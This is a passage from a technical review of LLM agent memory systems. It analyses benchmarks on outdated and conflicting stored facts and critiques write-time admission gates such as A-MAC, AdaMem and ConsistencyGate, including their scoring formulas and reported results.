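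*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) also found a gap between noticing a conflict and acting on it, in cases where the stored evidence cannot settle the conflict. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised such conflicts more reliably than they expressed suitable doubt or asked a helpful question.

### When the user has stated the connection

In STALE, a system has to work out that a broken leg affects cycling. The benchmark *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, ICML 2026) tests an apparently easier case, in which the conversation states how one fact depends on another. For example, the user says they will switch to a drug called Thrynexol if they develop high blood pressure, and later reports high blood pressure. If someone then asks which drug the user takes, the answer should be Thrynexol. *MEME* calls this type of question Cascade.

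In a second type, Absence, the earlier fact has changed but no rule supplies a new value. For example, if the user moves to another city, the old commuting time no longer applies, and the right answer is that the new commuting time is uncertain. The drug names and other values are fictitious, so models cannot answer from what they learned in training.

Six memory systems running on GPT-4.1 mini averaged 2.9% on Cascade and 1.4% on Absence, according to the conference abstract of *MEME* (2026). A corrected version of the paper leaves out ten mislabelled Absence questions and reports averages of 3% and 2%. To get credit, a system had to answer correctly both before and after the change, so it could not score by forgetting the original fact.

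GPT-4.1 mini also scored 3% on both types when it read the whole conversation, about 35,000 tokens, with no memory system, so the memory systems were not the only cause of failure. In an example that the paper traces through each system, the memory product Graphiti retrieved the rule and the old value but not the news of the change. Mem0 retrieved the news, but the model still gave the old value.

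The standard prompt may have lowered scores, since its instructions for five of the systems were to give only a value, which could discourage an answer of "uncertain". With instructions to find the rule, check for a change and then answer, Mem0's scores rose to 12% on Cascade and 38% on Absence. An ordinary agent would not be able to identify which questions need these instructions, and applying them to every question made some simpler answers worse.

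Claude Opus 4.7 managing a single text file scored highest, with 32% on Cascade and 60% on Absence in a subset of 20 conversations. It recorded which facts depended on which, and when one changed, it updated the dependent facts in the file. Using Opus cost about 23 times as much as using GPT-4.1 mini in the same system, though the conference abstract put the figure at about 70 times. Inside Mem0, Opus scored 3% on Cascade and 0% on Absence, because Mem0 splits conversation into separate facts and loses the wording that connects them.

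Explicit requests to forget something often failed too. The six systems got an average of 17% of deletion questions right. To get one right, a system had to recall a fact at first, then stop reporting it after the user asked for its removal. Some systems failed because they never recalled the fact at all.

### When the model sees both the old and the new fact

If the old entry stays in the store, retrieval may return it together with its replacement. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting harm in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using numbered statements in which a higher number means a newer fact. One statement is that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one is that Thomas Kyd wrote it, so the correct answer in this test is Kyd.

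For each of 74 questions, two models received four statements. In one condition, these were the newest answer and three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated answer replaced one of the unrelated statements. The prompt was the same in both conditions and explained that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. Adding the outdated answer reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 100% to 44.6%, and that of the larger and newer Qwen3-14B from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases where a right answer became wrong, the model gave the outdated answer.

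The models may have preferred Beaumarchais because they had learned about him in training, rather than because the statement naming him was older. He really did write *The Marriage of Figaro*, and many of the other outdated statements also match common knowledge that the made-up updates contradict. Training alone did not mislead the models, since both answered "Kyd" when the old statement was absent. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of an outdated statement from that of a familiar one. Poikarayil and colleagues point out that using unfamiliar names or reversing which fact comes first would help to separate them. They had also used the same 74 questions to develop the prompt.

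Retrieving more text did not help either. In a separate run with Qwen2.5-7B on 100 questions, accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, although the newest statement was always included. *StaleBench* (2026) also found that the rest of the retrieved text can greatly affect accuracy. Two methods returned the same top statement for all 468 queries, but when the model did not see dates, its accuracy differed by 65.6 percentage points between them.

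Dates should help a model choose the current fact, but they can also mislead it. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one set of tasks, the model had to act on a stored fact, such as the user's usual airline. When the stored fact was outdated, the models followed it 92 to 100% of the time, which is unsurprising because they had no other source for the answer.

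In the second set of tasks, a calendar entry in the prompt gives the correct meeting room, Room B, while a stored note gives Room A. Hu and Ramachandran made the note look increasingly current, for instance by dating it later than the calendar entry. They also varied the date and other features separately to measure the effect of each.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a plain outdated note | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
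| Followed the note that looked most current | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |
| Average effect of the later date (percentage points) | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |

The larger models ignored a plain outdated note but almost always followed an outdated note that looked current. They read dates well, and a date just one day later than the calendar entry's was enough to mislead them. Preferring the newer record is usually sensible, so the false date is as much to blame for these failures as the model's judgement. A memory system could produce such dates in practice if it stamped each entry with the day it last rewrote the entry instead of the day the user spoke.

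Removing the heading that identified the text as notes increased models' reliance on it by 23 to 39 points across all sizes. Adding an official-sounding source increased reliance by only 11 to 14 points. The smallest Qwen model followed the note more often when it came first, while the two largest followed it more often when it came last. As with Qwen, the larger Llama models were more easily misled by a later date, but the smallest Llama model did not tend to follow whatever came first.

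The problem also occurs outside memory. When Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong information as a document instead of a memory, the three smaller Qwen models followed it more often.

In another comparison, the prompt contained the old and current values with nothing to distinguish them, and the four models chose the current one 37% to 49% of the time. Adding sources and accurate dates raised this to 90% and 95% for the two larger models, and to 79% and 72% for the two smaller ones. When the prompt left out the old value, all four were correct at least 95% of the time. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether much larger ones would behave the same way.

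### How the memory writer removes signs that a fact is temporary

Without later evidence, an agent has to judge from the memory entry whether a fact is likely to still be true. The user's wording can help. For example, "I am working at Corvida" suggests more strongly than "I work at Corvida" that the job may be temporary. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory writers keep this difference. Its benchmark, LAPSE, consists of pairs of statements that differ only in the form of the verb.

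In the main test, three models wrote notes from 381 pairs of matching statements, one worded like "is working" and the other like "works". In 210 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works", or made a similar change, but left the "works" statement as it was. The reverse never happened. Eight other models showed the same pattern.

Memory products did the same. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the writer, Mem0 changed 49 of 128 such statements, Graphiti 47 of 95 and Letta (the successor to MemGPT) 62 of 90. Mem0 also dropped more obvious signs that a fact was temporary, removing "for now" from 91 of 128 statements and "at the moment" from 104 of another 128. In most of these notes, the only sign of time left was a date. Every system kept explicit end dates.

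The resulting notes are not false, and "The user works at Corvida" might well pass a check for support. But a model that reads this note in a later session has less reason to question whether the job has ended. When Panthi and colleagues showed three models notes that were eight months old, the models rated "is working" facts 16 to 32 points less likely to still hold than "works" facts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

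The effect on actions was less consistent. In one test, a model could either complete a request using the remembered fact or ask the user to confirm it first. GLM-5.2 went ahead without asking for 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 46% and 39%. Kimi K2.6 went ahead less often for "works" notes (58%) than for "is working" notes (66%), while GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note that was at least a month old. The test did not measure how often the remembered facts turned out to be wrong.

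Models can also mistake missing information for evidence that a fact is still true. Graphiti has a field for the date a fact stopped being true. When Panthi and colleagues displayed the empty field as "valid until: not set", all three models became more confident that the fact still held.

The rewriting may happen simply because notes about a user are usually in the simple present. A model that wrote every note in that style would produce the same one-way loss. Telling models to preserve the tense solved the problem for GPT-5.6 Luna but made two others worse. In an exploratory test, GLM-5.2 again treated the two forms differently when each record included the user's original words.

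The loss was less common in natural statements than in the artificial ones in LAPSE. Panthi and colleagues took the natural statements from existing collections of conversations, including real chats with ChatGPT. When the verb was the only sign that a fact might be temporary, each of the three main writers removed it in 5 to 9 of just under 30 cases.

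## Scoring candidates on usefulness, confidence, novelty, recency and type

A write-time gate may have good reason to reject a true statement. The user may never need it again, or the store may already hold it. A-MAC, the gate that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at Workday AI published in March 2026, weighs such reasons together with a check on whether the candidate resembles its source. It rates each candidate $m$ on five signals, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results:

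$$S(m)=w_U\,U(m)+w_C\,C(m)+w_N\,N(m)+w_R\,R(m)+w_T\,T(m)$$

If $S(m)$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, A-MAC admits the candidate. The signals are:

- **Usefulness**, $U(m)$. A language model estimates how much the candidate will help in future sessions. This is the only signal that needs a model call.
- **Confidence**, $C(m)=\text{ROUGE-L}(m,s)$. This is the word overlap between the candidate and $s$, the text it came from.
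- **Novelty**, $N(m)=1-\max_{m'}\cos(m,m')$. A-MAC compares the candidate's embedding with that of every stored entry $m'$ and subtracts the highest similarity from 1. An exact duplicate gets 0.
- **Recency**, $R(m)=e^{-\lambda t}$. Here $t$ is the time since the remark and $\lambda$ sets how fast the score decays.
- **Type**, $T(m)$. Simple rules sort the candidate by kind of content, and each kind has a preset score. A lasting preference, for example, should score higher than a passing mood.

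Developers can look up the five ratings and see why the gate admitted or rejected an entry. That is harder with a system such as Mem0, where a language model makes the whole decision.

Recency does little to separate candidates in a gate that runs during the conversation. If $\lambda$ makes the recency score halve every three days, a remark still scores 0.998 after ten minutes, so every new candidate gets almost the same bonus. Recency could separate candidates only if the system were processing a backlog of old conversations. It also measures the age of the remark, not of the fact. "I worked at Corvida in 2009" and "I start at Corvida on Monday" are equally recent if Alice says both today.

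Scoring for novelty keeps out duplicates, but it also lowers the scores of corrections, because they closely resemble the entries they correct. A-MAC has a separate rule for candidates that conflict with stored entries.

### What word overlap can detect

Confidence is the only one of the five signals that concerns whether the conversation supports the candidate. A-MAC bases it on a measure from *ROUGE* (2004), which describes a software package that grades automatic summaries by counting the words and word sequences they share with summaries written by people. The version A-MAC uses, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of this series by the length of each text to get precision and recall, then combines them in the same way as F1.

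Suppose the source text is "Alice graduated from university in 2012". The false candidate "Alice graduated from university in 2015" shares five of its six words with the source, in the same order, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. The true candidate "Alice finished her degree in 2012" shares only "Alice", "in" and "2012", so it scores 3/6, or 0.50. The table shows three more cases.

| Source | Candidate | Supported? | ROUGE-L |
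|---|---|---|---|
| Alice graduated from university in 2012 | Alice finished her degree in 2012 | Yes | 0.50 |
| The same | Alice graduated from university in 2015 | No | 0.83 |
| The same | Alice never graduated from university in 2012 | No | 0.92 |
| The same | Alice is a manager at Google | No | 0.17 |
| Rumor has it Alice was promoted to admin | Alice was promoted to admin | No | 0.77 |

Word overlap can flag the Google job, because nothing like it came up in the conversation. It misses the changed year, the added "never" and the dropped hedge, which all score higher than the true paraphrase. Any minimum score high enough to reject any of these errors would also reject the paraphrase. The problem is worse for longer statements, since one wrong word in twenty lowers the score by only 0.05.

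An exact copy of the sentence about 2012 has an overlap score of 1, and any change lowers the score. But a memory writer has to reword its source, if only to replace "I" with "Alice" and "last May" with a date. This makes overlap less reliable, because a gate cannot treat every difference as a mistake.

The same problem arises when researchers use ROUGE to judge whether a model's answer is factually correct. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that ROUGE fails to recognise different wordings of the same answer, gives credit for false matches and is sensitive to answer length. Some methods for detecting false answers scored well under ROUGE but did much worse under a standard closer to human judgement.

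The weighted sum adds a second difficulty. Take equal weights of 0.2, and suppose that the two statements about Alice's graduation both get 0.8 for usefulness, 0.9 for novelty, 1 for recency and 0.9 for type. These figures are invented, but the statements cover the same topic and arrived at the same time, so there is little reason for their ratings to differ. The totals are:

$$S(\text{2015, false})=0.2\times(0.8+0.83+0.9+1+0.9)=0.886$$

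$$S(\text{2012, true})=0.2\times(0.8+0.50+0.9+1+0.9)=0.820$$

Both are well above 0.55, the threshold A-MAC's developers chose, and the false statement scores higher. With the same four ratings, the invented job at Google would score 0.754 and also enter the store. Even a confidence score of zero would leave a total of 0.72, so a candidate that looks useful, new, recent and of the right type can get in with no support. A-MAC could also require a minimum confidence score, which would stop the Google entry, but a minimum low enough to admit the true paraphrase would also admit the wrong year.

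Zhang and Li argue that gates like A-MAC cannot detect false facts, because a memory with the wrong year scores as high on relevance, novelty and recency as one with the right year. Their summary of A-MAC leaves out the confidence signal, which A-MAC includes to detect such errors. The omission makes little difference to their argument when only a single detail is wrong.

### Learning the weights and threshold

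A-MAC learns its weights from candidates labelled by whether later tasks need them. It searches for the combination that gives the highest F1, using cross-validation: the labelled candidates are split into several parts, the weights are fitted on all but one part and tested on the part left out, and this repeats until each part has served as the test. Type received the largest weight.

The weights therefore reflect the topics of the training conversations and what the later tasks required. To use A-MAC for a software agent, for example, a team would need labelled candidates from software work.

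Scoring takes 2,644 milliseconds, of which the model call for usefulness takes 2,580, or 97.6%. Novelty takes 32 milliseconds, confidence 18, type 14 and recency less than one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report that A-MAC is 31% faster than A-MEM, which took 3,831 milliseconds, but A-MEM spends that time annotating each note, which A-MAC does not do.

### How much better than storing everything?

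A-MAC reached an F1 of 0.583 on the test data, compared with 0.541 for A-MEM. Its precision was higher (0.417 against 0.371) and its recall was slightly lower (0.972 against 1).

The differences are small in absolute terms. These rates fit a test set with as few as 36 good candidates. If there were 36, A-MEM admitted all of them along with 61 unneeded ones, and A-MAC admitted 35 along with 49 unneeded ones. A-MAC would then have stored 12 fewer useless entries but missed one useful one. A-MEM is also easy to beat on this measure because it is designed to organise notes, not reject them.

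The labels mark whether an entry was needed, not whether it was true. A-MAC's F1 of 0.583 is therefore no evidence that it stores fewer hallucinated or obsolete facts, which is the problem the paper opens with. Its precision of 0.417 means that 58% of the entries it stored were not needed, though those entries were not necessarily wrong.

A fairer comparison is with storing every candidate. The paper doesn't report a score for this, but its results at different thresholds on the cross-validation data allow an estimate. At thresholds of 0.30 and 0.40, A-MAC admitted 100 candidates, including all 36 good ones. Since the number was the same at both thresholds, 100 was probably all the candidates. Storing everything would then give a precision of 0.36, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.529, compared with an F1 of 0.571 at the best threshold, 0.55.

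The same results can be taken apart further. Precision, recall and the number admitted at each threshold determine how many good candidates fall between one threshold and the next:

| A-MAC score | Candidates | Good | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
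| 0.70 and above | 42 | 16 | 38% |

A-MAC seems able to identify a group of candidates that are mostly not worth storing, since only 2 of the 17 below its threshold were good. Some of this may be luck, because the numbers are small and the developers chose the threshold on the same data. Above the threshold, higher-scoring candidates were no more likely to be good. The 42 candidates with the highest scores included about the same share of good ones as the whole set. The paper states that thresholds of 0.65 and higher improve precision marginally, but its results show precision falling from 0.410 at the best threshold to 0.368 and 0.381.

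A developer can therefore use A-MAC's score to discard the least promising candidates, but not to rank the rest. If a store had room for only half of the remaining candidates, choosing by score would do little better than choosing at random.

### Results that do not fit together

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also divided test conversations into personal ones, with 127 samples and an F1 of 0.482, and professional ones, with 98 samples and an F1 of 0.338. These two figures are hard to square with the overall 0.583. Another way to write F1 is

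$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of good candidates admitted, $FP$ the number of bad ones admitted and $FN$ the number of good ones rejected. When two groups are combined, their numerators add up and so do their denominators, so the combined F1 always lies between the two separate ones. If the 225 samples make up the whole test set, its F1 cannot be higher than 0.482. Either the two groups leave out part of the test set, or the overall score comes from different decisions.

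The paper suggests that personal conversations did better because people state their preferences openly in them. The gap could also reflect a larger share of good candidates, which raises F1 even if the gate is no better at finding them. A gate that admitted everything would get the same two scores if about 32% of the personal candidates and 20% of the professional ones were good.

It is also unclear what data A-MAC was tested on. The paper describes LoCoMo as 30 conversations of 15 to 40 turns, in settings that include assistants and technical support. But the LoCoMo dataset from Maharana and colleagues has ten much longer conversations, which *RecMem* (2026), a study of another memory system, describes as casual chats between two people. Until this is resolved, it is best not to compare A-MAC's scores with other LoCoMo results.

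### Why the type of content matters so much

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues removed the signals one at a time to see which mattered. Removing type lowered F1 by 0.107, the largest drop, while removing confidence lowered it by only 0.015. That small drop is weak evidence about whether confidence catches false statements, because the labels do not mark which statements are false. A perfect detector of false statements could score badly on this test if most of the useless candidates were true.

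Removing type lowers F1 to 0.476, well below A-MEM's score, but this probably overstates how much type matters. Any gate can admit everything if its threshold is low enough, which would give an F1 of 0.529 on data like the cross-validation set. The lower score suggests that the threshold no longer suited the remaining four signals. Removing type changes the range of the totals, so a threshold of 0.55 may reject far more candidates than before.

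Type is plausibly a good guide to usefulness. Questions about a long friendship tend to concern jobs, families, tastes and plans, and seldom what somebody had for lunch. A rule can often recognise such content from its wording, takes 14 milliseconds and gives the same answer every time. But an agent that plans meals does need to remember lunches, so how well the rule works depends on how well its preset scores match what users later ask.

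A statement's type doesn't show whether it is true. "Alice is allergic to nuts" and "Alice is allergic to shellfish" are the same type of statement, so they get the same type score whichever is true. Scoring by type can even favour an error. If the memory writer records a remark about stress at work as an anxiety disorder, the invented diagnosis looks like a lasting fact about the user's health, while the original remark looks like a passing state, so rules that prefer lasting facts would score the diagnosis higher. The model that rates usefulness might do the same, because a medical condition would matter in many later sessions if it were real.

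### Learning what each user needs

A-MAC applies the same weights to all users, although people differ in what they want an agent to remember. A manager may care about decisions and deadlines, and a training partner about workout times. *AdaMem* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns these differences from feedback.

AdaMem keeps a written policy for each person the agent talks to. A policy might be to store final business decisions and deadlines and ignore small talk. The policy goes into the memory writer's prompt, so it influences which candidates the writer proposes and is not strictly a gate. The writer also receives the session date and an instruction to replace words such as "tomorrow" with actual dates.

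At the end of each week, the agent answers questions about what it should have remembered, and the user corrects its mistakes. The agent then edits the policy, loosening it where the writer did not store an answer that was in the conversation and tightening it where irrelevant entries misled the model. It tests the new version on questions from earlier weeks and goes back to the old one if the results are worse.

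Chen, Tu and colleagues tested this on five simulated stories, each ten weeks long, in which an assistant talks with several characters. The characters often discuss the same subjects but want different things remembered. In one condition, the user explains each correction, for example by saying that they only care about schedules, and in the other the user gives only the right answer. They used Mem0, which extracts facts the same way for everyone, as the comparison.

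| Memory writer | Feedback | Mem0, correct answers | AdaMem, correct answers | Entries stored (Mem0 / AdaMem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Explained | 76.2% | 85.2% | 430 / 371 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Answer only | 80.2% | 82.0% | 407 / 380 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Explained | 80.4% | 84.8% | 378 / 352 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Answer only | 83.2% | 85.4% | 391 / 355 |

On average, AdaMem answered about 84% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% for Mem0, and stored roughly 9% fewer entries. In the first setting, the gain was largest for questions about emotions and attitudes, where accuracy rose from 64% to 80%. Accuracy on facts and numbers barely changed, from 93% to 94%, because an ordinary memory writer already stores most of them. Accuracy on schedules rose from 83% to 93%, and converting relative dates may have contributed.

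Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Mem0's writer does not use the feedback, yet its scores differ by three to four points between the two kinds of feedback, about as much as the average gain from AdaMem. A later test with 20 new stories, in the setting where AdaMem had gained nine points, found a gain of only 1.45 points (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 3.25), so the true effect could be zero. When Gemini judged the same answers, the gain was 1.55 points and the interval just excluded zero. AdaMem did better on 12 of the 20 stories with the first judge and on 11 with Gemini.

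The evidence that it helps retrieval is stronger. In the tenth week of the original test, the first five entries retrieved contained the needed evidence 68% of the time with AdaMem and 50% with Mem0. The advantage held when Chen, Tu and colleagues mixed unrelated requests into the conversations, up to five times the original amount of text. AdaMem then stored 14 to 19% fewer entries than Mem0 and found the needed evidence 11 to 13 percentage points more often. Its answers were not always more accurate, however. Its accuracy was 5.4 points higher than Mem0's with the least added text and 7.2 points higher with the most, but 0.2 points lower with a middling amount.

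One reason may be that the retrieved entries were still too often about the wrong person. In an analysis of the first setting, 35% of AdaMem's top five entries were about a character other than the one in the question, compared with 31% for Mem0.

AdaMem's memory could in principle be much better. With a store of only the facts that the characters wanted remembered, about 120 entries, the model answered 96% of the questions. AdaMem's store was three times as large. By the tenth week, the policies it had learned from explained feedback agreed more than 80% with the characters' real preferences, and 81 to 86% of the memory writer's entries matched the policy in force. Yet the F1 of those entries against the facts that the characters wanted remembered was only 40% with DeepSeek and 47% with Gemini. When users did not explain their corrections, the policies' agreement with real preferences stalled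 at 53 to 63%.

The 96% does not show that discarding facts improves answers, because the model did just as well when it read the complete conversations, which at ten weeks were still short enough to fit in its context window. The questions also covered only what each character had wanted remembered. A strict policy would do worse when a user asks about something they had never cared about before.

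Like A-MAC, AdaMem selects entries for usefulness, not truth. It measures precision as the share of entries that match the user's preferences, whether or not they are correct. The user corrects wrong answers, so the feedback could in principle reveal false entries, but AdaMem can only diagnose that the writer missed a subject or stored something irrelevant. Storing the wrong deadline for a project is neither of these errors. The policy already covers deadlines, and making it stricter or looser would not prevent the writer from storing another wrong one.

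## Checking a candidate against the conversation it came from

If a user gives a deadline of 4 May and the memory writer records 14 May, a gate that compares the candidate with the conversation can catch the mistake, but one that selects for usefulness will miss it.

### What support means

The conversation must support everything a candidate says, including how its parts are connected. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", which needs evidence for the move, for the job and for the claim that the job led to the move.

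A supported statement can still be false, as when Alice misremembers the year she graduated. If the memory writer guesses from a remark about the Space Needle that Alice lives in Seattle, the entry is unsupported even if she does live there. A support check does not stop someone who plants a false claim, because an accurate record of a lie is still supported. A published consistency check that Li and colleagues tested rejected at most 18% of false candidates.

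Support also differs from the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to a statement being true. A model can assign a high probability to water boiling at 100 °C when nobody in the conversation has mentioned it, and a low probability to an unusual middle name that the user has clearly spelled out.

A system can also ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers match, but a model can repeat a mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected science and trivia questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its main response and in 15 further samples. They scored methods for telling these errors from correct answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method based on disagreement between samples scored 0.36 to 0.54 on these repeated errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied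 between samples.

That failure follows almost directly from how the researchers selected the errors. The confidence result is more informative. The probability the models gave that their own answers were true scored 0.53 to 0.75 on the repeated errors and 0.67 to 0.85 on the others.

These questions came without a source text, so the models could rely only on their training. A support check gives the model a passage to compare with the candidate, which should make the task easier. The study still suggests using a different model as the checker. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

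### The argument for a check on correctness

In July 2026, Zhang and Li published ConsistencyGate, a gate that scores candidates on support. They argue that the gate needs a signal that depends on correctness because an agent may reuse a false entry many times, better retrieval does not keep the entry out of the prompt, and a false fact can be as useful, new and recent as the true one. To get this signal, they propose checking whether the source text supports the candidate.

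If two statements differ only in a year and get the same ratings for usefulness, novelty and recency, any formula based on those ratings gives them the same score, even with better learned weights. This argument is weaker for false facts in general, because a usefulness score would remove some of them by accident if the facts a writer invents tended to be vague or trivial.

The conclusion assumes that people mostly tell the agent the truth. If they don't, support from the conversation is weak evidence that a candidate is correct. The conclusion also leaves open when the check should run, because a system that keeps the source text could make the same comparison after retrieval.

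### How ConsistencyGate scores a candidate

ConsistencyGate gives a language model the source text $c$ and the candidate $m$ and asks how strongly the text supports the candidate. The model answers with a number from 0 to 1. The prompt defines 0 as unsupported or contradicted, 0.5 as partly supported or ambiguous, and 1 as fully and directly supported, and it tells the model not to use outside knowledge. The gate asks $K$ times, normally five, and averages the ratings $s_k$:

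$$\hat p(m\mid c)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

The gate admits the candidate if its average rating is at least 0.7. For example, it admits a candidate with ratings of 1, 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.8, which average 0.94, and rejects one with ratings of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.62. Such a rating can in principle stay high when the writer rewords a sentence and drop when one digit changes, unlike the word overlap that Zhang and colleagues use in A-MAC.

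A faster version asks a yes/no question and needs only one pass through the model. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. The gate reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and computes

$$\hat p_{\log}(m\mid c)=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, the score is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. Scoring a candidate this way takes 23 to 28 milliseconds, compared with 264 to 363 milliseconds for five ratings.

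For developers who cannot tune the threshold, Zhang and Li offer one that rises from 0.4 when the store is empty to 0.8 when it is full. A candidate could then pass early on but fail later with the same evidence. With Qwen2.5-32B, this rule left 5.9% contamination on synthetic data, compared with 1.2% for the fixed threshold.

### Results on planted errors

Zhang and Li built three benchmarks, each with equal numbers of true and false statements:

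- **MemContam** is synthetic. It uses five short passages, including a biography, a recipe and a spacecraft log. Qwen2.5-32B generated 1,000 true statements about them and 1,000 false ones, and the gate checked each against its passage.
- **LoCoMo-Contam** takes five facts from each of the ten LoCoMo conversations. A model changed one detail in each, so that "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" became a move from Germany. It then rewrote both versions as chat messages, which makes 50 true and 50 false probes.
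- **MSC-Contam** does the same with 41 facts about the characters in 20 MSC conversations, such as how long somebody has worked as a nurse.

Without a gate, contamination is 50% by design on all three datasets. With Qwen2.5-32B as both memory writer and checker, ConsistencyGate reduced it to 1.2% on MemContam, 34.1% on LoCoMo-Contam and 36.7% on MSC-Contam. It admitted all the true statements on MemContam, 58% on LoCoMo-Contam and 93% on MSC-Contam.

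Contamination and recall together determine how many true and false probes were admitted. On LoCoMo-Contam, 58% of the 50 true probes were admitted, which is 29. Those 29 make up 65.9% of all admitted probes, so the total is 44 and the other 15 were false. The same calculation gives 22 of 41 false probes for MSC-Contam. The table also includes the other three models that Zhang and Li tested.

| Checking model | MemContam, contamination | LoCoMo-Contam, contamination | True / false admitted, of 50 each | MSC-Contam, contamination | True / false admitted, of 41 each |
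|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.2% | 34.1% | 29 / 15 | 36.7% | 38 / 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 18.9% | 30 / 7 | 26.9% | 38 / 14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.0% | 29.7% | 26 / 11 | 40.0% | 39 / 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% | 19.0% | 34 / 8 | 32.1% | 38 / 18 |

With Qwen, contamination was similar on the two conversational benchmarks, but for different reasons. The gate was strict on LoCoMo-Contam, where it rejected 70% of the false probes and 42% of the true ones, and lenient on MSC-Contam, where it admitted more than half of the false probes.

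The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for a result of 15 out of 50 runs from 19% to 44%. The comparison between models is also uneven, because Gemma and Scout used the rising threshold. With the fixed threshold, Scout's contamination on MemContam falls from 14% to 0.3%.

Zhang and Li acknowledge that the result on MemContam is close to a best case. The passages are short and clear, and some of the false statements are crude. One method of producing them replaces a name such as "MIT" with the word "Another", and a second adds "which is incorrect" to the end of a true sentence.

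Some of the false probes that got in were probably harmless. One planted error changed the date of a dance class, but the memory writer left out the date and extracted only "Jon and Gina attended a dance class together". The gate admitted this, and the benchmark counted it as a false fact. The benchmark may also have counted a whole message as admitted when only one of several facts from it got in. Otherwise, it is hard to explain why a gate that admitted each fact at random with a probability of 60% let in 86 of the 100 LoCoMo-Contam probes.

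All the planted errors were meant to change the content of a statement. Models seem to find it harder to spot a dropped hedge, which leaves the content in place. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, asked models whether stored memories would mislead a later reader. Of 20 misleading memories, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 and Claude Sonnet 5 missed 10. When the models passed a misleading memory, they tended to explain that it preserved the core fact. ConsistencyGate asks a different question, about support, and might do better, but none of its benchmarks tests this.

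### Why more ratings help so little

Using ten ratings instead of one raised Qwen's precision on MemContam from 0.931 to 0.944, but increased the time per candidate from 75 to 683 milliseconds. For the other three models, precision changed by half a percentage point or less. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 had a larger effect, increasing precision from 0.931 to 0.988 for Qwen and from 0.857 to 0.997 for Scout.

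ConsistencyGate repeats one question about one candidate and, despite its name, does not test whether several samples agree. Suppose the model's ratings of a candidate vary independently around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $K$ ratings then has variance $\sigma^2/K$, so more ratings bring the average closer to $\mu$ but do not change $\mu$. If the model misreads the passage and tends to rate a false candidate at 0.9, asking ten times makes the wrong decision more likely than asking once.

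The one-pass version had a precision of at least 0.984 on MemContam with all four models. With every model, it left more contamination on LoCoMo-Contam than five ratings did. The difference was larger for Qwen (40.0% compared with 34.1%) than for Llama 3.3 (19.4% compared with 19.0%). Zhang and Li conclude that long conversations require several ratings, and they recommend the one-pass version for clean text such as documents and tool outputs.

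The difference may come from the stricter yes/no prompt rather than the number of ratings. That prompt requires the text to support the fact "directly and explicitly" and allows no middle answer. Testing a single 0-to-1 rating on LoCoMo-Contam would separate the two explanations, but the experiments that varied $K$ all used MemContam.

### What happens when memory already holds the right answer

On the two conversational benchmarks, the agent first read the whole conversation and filled its memory store. The researchers then placed the correct version of every probe fact directly in the store, bypassing the gate, before sending the agent the true and false messages. For each fact that the writer extracted, the gate searched the store for related entries and used those as its source text.

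For LoCoMo-Contam and MSC-Contam, the researchers added the correct facts to the store beforehand. The agent's answers could hardly improve, because the right fact was there whatever the gate did. The F1 of Qwen's answers went from 0.227 to 0.230 on LoCoMo-Contam and from 0.338 to 0.356 on MSC-Contam. On MemContam, where the researchers did not add the correct facts beforehand, it rose from 0.474 to 0.840.

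Second, these benchmarks test whether a candidate fits the agent's existing memory, when that memory includes the right answer, rather than whether the message it came from supports it. A message in which Caroline mentions moving from Germany fully supports the entry "Caroline moved from Germany", so a gate that read only that message should admit it. The gate could reject the entry because the store already listed Sweden as the country she moved from.

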